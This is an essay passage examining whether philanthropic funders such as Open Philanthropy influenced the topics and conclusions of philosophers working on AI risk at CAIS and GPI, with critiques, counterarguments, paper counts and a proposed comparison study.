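The most detailed complaint came from inside the field, from Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. This approach combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and transhumanism, the view that technologically enhanced successors to humans would have great value.

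Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold all these views, yet Bostrom's definition of existential risk assumes them. Under his original definition, living sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. They also objected that Ord's book *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest risk but recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. Researchers seemed more willing to propose bans in biology, perhaps because a techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but doesn't need dangerous experiments on viruses, though they conceded that people might simply think bans are more feasible in biology.

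Their evidence about money is more limited. They calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risk by December 2021. They also noted that wealthy donors often hold advisory positions, and that the techno-utopian approach seemed to "resonate" with key funders such as Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. But the philosophers may have persuaded the donors, since Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety. Even in that case, the donors could still decide which philosophers' ideas spread.

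As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to judge policy proposals. They also wanted the field to have more varied researchers and fewer conflicts of interest. They cited work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones, because people who think alike get stuck in the same places. That result assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. Philosophers often disagree about which answer is better, so the result supports diversity less firmly in philosophy than in engineering.

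Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied the AI safety community from outside. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how members develop and maintain the community, focusing on four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said they began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund.

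Ahmed and her co-authors concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforced each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and then write for the forums that had first drawn them in. Ahmed told the podcast Overthink that members post research without peer review and build on it very quickly, and that the ideas wouldn't have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy.

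Ahmed and colleagues' account partly fits the CAIS fellows, who posted drafts on LessWrong but also sent papers to journals whose referees had no stake in the program. The account describes the whole community, in which philosophers are a minority, and deliberately leaves out most of the parallel communities. It can explain how a belief spreads among members, but it can't measure how far the money changed anyone's beliefs because it has no comparison group of similar people outside the community.

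The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher argument. They traced the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" combines the initials of seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

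An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and Gallow's calculations about random desires don't depend on eugenics. But Gebru and Torres also urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of AGI. Many of the funded papers don't discuss that choice. A philosopher who asks how to make a very general agent accept shutdown usually assumes that someone will build one. Crary (2026) makes a related complaint in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, that longtermism encourages people to play down the harm and environmental damage AI companies already cause.

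Thorstad, GPI's most persistent internal sceptic, later wrote about the donors themselves. Jacobine shared one of Thorstad's blog posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024 (*Billionaire philanthropy*, 2024). Thorstad compared today's donors with the Christian philanthropists of Rome and the industrialists of America's Gilded Age. He suggested that rich donors find it hard to criticise the institutions that made them rich, and tend to apply the methods of their own industry to very different problems. He thought this might also help explain why effective altruists had been so cool towards critics who wanted political and economic reform.

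### Bias or conflict of interest?

Richard Yetter Chappell, a runner-up in AI Impacts' philosophy competition, objected in the discussion under *Billionaire philanthropy*. He argued that critics should show that a different use of the money would do more good before explaining why donors had missed it. Otherwise, anyone could use the same kind of explanation against the critics. For example, someone could say that Thorstad is hostile to billionaires because, as a humanities professor, he faces pressure from left-wing colleagues.

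Another participant replied that "conflict of interest" was a kinder and more useful idea than bias, since nobody has to prove that a conflict distorted a decision. He compared activities by how much outsiders can see. Chess players can't hide anything that matters, so a critic should look at the moves and ignore the players' motives. A politician may vote on secret information, so motives matter a great deal. He put philosophy near chess and philanthropy somewhere in the middle.

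For these programs, the comparison supports Chappell on published papers and Thorstad on grants. Anyone can check Thornley's proofs without knowing who funded him, but outsiders can't check why a funder rejected a proposal, and no one can check a paper that a philosopher decided not to write.

Any influence donors have on a movement may differ from what Thorstad expects. A third participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded work against mass incarceration when few effective altruists were interested in it, and guessed that its donors had moved the movement to the left on several issues.

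### Influence on answers

The funding does not appear to have pushed philosophers toward a single conclusion. Nine of the papers that CAIS credits to its fellows concern catastrophe or the control of powerful AI systems. Three of them weaken an argument for expecting disaster or describe a safer way to build AI: Gallow's on instrumental convergence, Thornley's on coherence theorems, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's on language agents. Two make the problem look harder: Thornley's on shutdown theorems, written during the same fellowship as the coherence paper, and D'Alessandro's on moral rules. The other four mostly propose designs or compare possible futures.

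GPI's record is similar. Its largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, but Thorstad and Bales criticized well-known arguments for longtermism and for the view that AI is dangerous while they worked there. When Cremer and Kemp argued that expected value is an unreliable guide to the long-run future, they cited two GPI working papers, one by Mogensen and one by Mogensen and Thorstad. GPI also kept Thorstad on as a senior research affiliate after he had moved to Vanderbilt and was writing his critical blog, according to Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*.

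The sceptical winners of the essay contest are weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy had asked for objections and saw them before it paid. When it announced the results, it said it remained interested in "challenges to the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". That suggests it will pay for disagreement it has asked for, but is little evidence of how it would respond to a philosopher who volunteers an unwelcome conclusion halfway through a fellowship.

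Most of the sceptical papers also leave the funder with reasons to keep funding AI risk research. Someone who accepts Gallow's argument can still think that AI risk deserves more research, and may even think that his paper shows how useful philosophers are. A harder test of independence is whether funded researchers can argue that the donors have too much power or should spend their money elsewhere, and Thorstad has argued both.

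Cremer and Kemp wrote a paper that criticised work by MacAskill, and Cremer reported that it was a miserable experience. She said that some senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper, mostly for fear of offending funders, and that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it. Others thanked them privately but didn't want to be named. Cremer didn't know whether the fear of losing money was justified. MacAskill was sorry to hear all this, and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism or to help find other support for it.

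People on both sides of the funding question can cite this episode as evidence. The paper was published, its authors worked at institutes supported by the donors they criticised, and one of its main targets offered money for more criticism. But grantees can censor themselves even if a funder never punishes anyone. If ten researchers each consider writing such a paper and nine decide that it's too risky, the public sees one critical paper and concludes that criticism is welcome.

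### Influence on questions

The table below sorts 14 papers from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) fellowship by main subject. It covers the 13 research papers that CAIS announced between February and October 2023, and "AI Wellbeing", which the fellowship also supported.

| Main subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or control of powerful AI | 9 | Shutdown, absolute constraints, instrumental convergence |
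| Present uses of AI | 2 | Replacing human research participants, predicting what patients would want |
| Deception, both now and in future | 1 | "AI Deception" |
| How to interpret language models | 1 | Harding's paper on representation |
| AI wellbeing | 1 | "AI Wellbeing" |

So about two thirds of the papers concern catastrophe or control, and one in seven is mainly about present uses of AI. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Thornley's paper on coherence theorems could count as pure decision theory, which would reduce the first group to eight. It would take several such changes to alter these proportions much.

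GPI's publication list has about two papers on digital minds for every three on AI risk, so the institute paid more attention to the interests of machines than CAIS did. But its agenda on AI had no separate section for harms that people already suffer, such as an algorithm that rejects job applicants because of their race.

CAIS asked for work on existential risk, and unsurprisingly most of the work it got was on that subject. Several fellows had previously worked on quite different subjects, and the full-time program left little time for those, so it clearly affected what they worked on in 2023. It is less certain whether the program changed their interests permanently, because many philosophers without funding also took up AI after ChatGPT was released.

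GPI had received Open Philanthropy's money for five years before its first listed papers on AI risk appeared in 2023, which counts against the idea that the funder dictated its topics. The institute did focus on longtermism from early on, as Open Philanthropy would have wished, but its founders already believed in it.

Chappell, who defends the donors, agrees that they influence which topics philosophers work on. In his essay *When is philosophy worth funding?*, he lists "mission alignment" as an advantage of research institutes, because they can expect their staff to work on relevant problems, which an ordinary department can't. He also has the impression that funders prefer specific, practical problems, such as AI safety or digital minds, to general ethical theory. He thinks they undervalue theory, which can change how people see everything else. A commenter instead wanted more philosophers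 helping to improve actual policies and fewer looking for a new argument for utilitarianism.

A funder can properly choose a topic, just as a cancer charity can fund research on cancer and not on heart disease. The choice becomes a problem if readers mistake the number of papers on a danger for evidence of its importance. Most people know roughly how many die of cancer and of heart disease, whatever the charities publish. They have no such figures for AI takeover, so many articles in respectable journals may influence them more than they should.

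In July 2023, while the fellowship was still running, two fellows, Harding and Kirk-Giannini, published an op-ed in the *Boston Globe* arguing against a choice between present and future harms, because both matter. They developed this view in *What Is AI Safety?*, which defines the field so broadly that a study of biased hiring software belongs to it as much as a theorem about off switches does. CAIS had paid them both to work on its questions, and they ended up arguing that the field should address a wider range. The count suggests that the other fellows' research moved less in that direction.

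### Careers and dependence on one funder

Chappell also explains how money keeps people in the field. Permanent jobs in philosophy are so scarce that even excellent young researchers often fail to get one, and a postdoc at an institute gives them another chance. An institute that chooses its postdocs partly for their interest in its mission therefore influences which philosophers are still in the field when departments hire.

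Philanthropic funding helped bring at least one sceptic into the debate. Thorstad has said that he came to longtermism mostly because GPI offered him a job during the pandemic. Without that offer, he might have kept writing about bounded rationality instead of becoming a well-informed critic of longtermism. Tarsney, who had also raised doubts about longtermism at GPI, later received Open Philanthropy funding at the University of Texas. These cases rule out a policy of funding only believers, but two cases are too few to establish that sceptics do as well as believers.

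GPI came to rely heavily on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the donations reported in GPI's first annual report and about 81% of those reported the following year. Philosophers there had contracts for a few years and no tenure, so a post could have disappeared if Open Philanthropy had lost interest, however good the research was. A researcher in that position might wonder what the funder thinks even if nobody threatens them.

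How much funded philosophers should worry about disagreeing with their donors depends on where they expect to work next. Philosophy departments mostly reward publications in good journals, where a clever refutation of an argument does as well as a defence of it. Thorstad, Barrett, Gallow and D'Alessandro all got university posts. Someone who hopes to stay in full-time AI risk research has fewer possible employers, and many of those depend on the same few donors.

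The Global Priorities Institute hoped that certain researchers would carry on its work after it closed. Most of them will have to do so alongside teaching or find another funder, which narrows the choice again.

In 2023, a second round of the CAIS fellowship and jobs at CAIS both seemed possible, so fellows had some reason to stay on good terms with the funder. But the award was short, and there was no second round. By 2024 most of the fellows with known posts worked for universities that owed CAIS nothing, and they could have disowned their fellowship papers without losing much.

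### Disclosure

Some recipients have been open about their funding. Gallow says at the top of his online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) that he wrote it as part of the CAIS fellowship. Chappell opens his essay on funding by warning that he is arguing for more support for people like himself. He also mentions that the Forethought Foundation and Longview Philanthropy had paid for some of his time.

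Disclosure gets harder when money passes through several organisations. Gallow's note names CAIS, but a reader would have to look up CAIS's grants to learn that Open Philanthropy supported the fellowship, and look further to find that Good Ventures supplied the money. A philosopher can honestly name their immediate funder and still leave readers unaware that a paper, the institute that published it and the prize it won all depended on one couple. Cremer has proposed that every effective altruist institution list its funders on its website and report conflicts of interest in its grantmaking in detail. That would help readers judge the papers they see, but they still wouldn't know which proposals the funders had rejected.

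### What a fair test would need

People who apply for an AI safety fellowship are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues before they receive any money. If fellows are more worried than the profession as a whole afterwards, that difference alone doesn't show that the fellowship changed their minds.

The best comparison would be between the fellows and the candidates CAIS interviewed in 2022 but narrowly turned down, who presumably had similar abilities and interests. A researcher could collect what both groups published in the three years before and after the decision, remove the names and acknowledgements, and ask independent readers to record each paper's topic and conclusion. If the fellows' work shifted towards catastrophic risk and the rejected applicants' work didn't, the fellowship would be a likely cause. The release of ChatGPT would be a better explanation if both groups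 shifted equally.

Even this test would be weak with such small numbers. Suppose six of the twelve fellows later worked mainly on AI risk, compared with three of twelve rejected applicants. A gap at least that large in the fellows' favour would appear by chance about one time in five even if the fellowship made no difference. A convincing study would have to combine several programs, perhaps including GPI's summer visitors.

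Cremer and Kemp didn't attempt a comparison of this kind, and Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe a single community. The program page lists only the people CAIS chose, so an outsider would need CAIS's records and the rejected applicants' consent to identify the others. A quicker study could use the submissions to the *Philosophical Studies* special issue, most of which came from outside the fellowship. The editors could ask every author about their funding and compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers, including those the journal rejected. This approach would miss philosophers who never wrote a paper because they thought no funder would like it.
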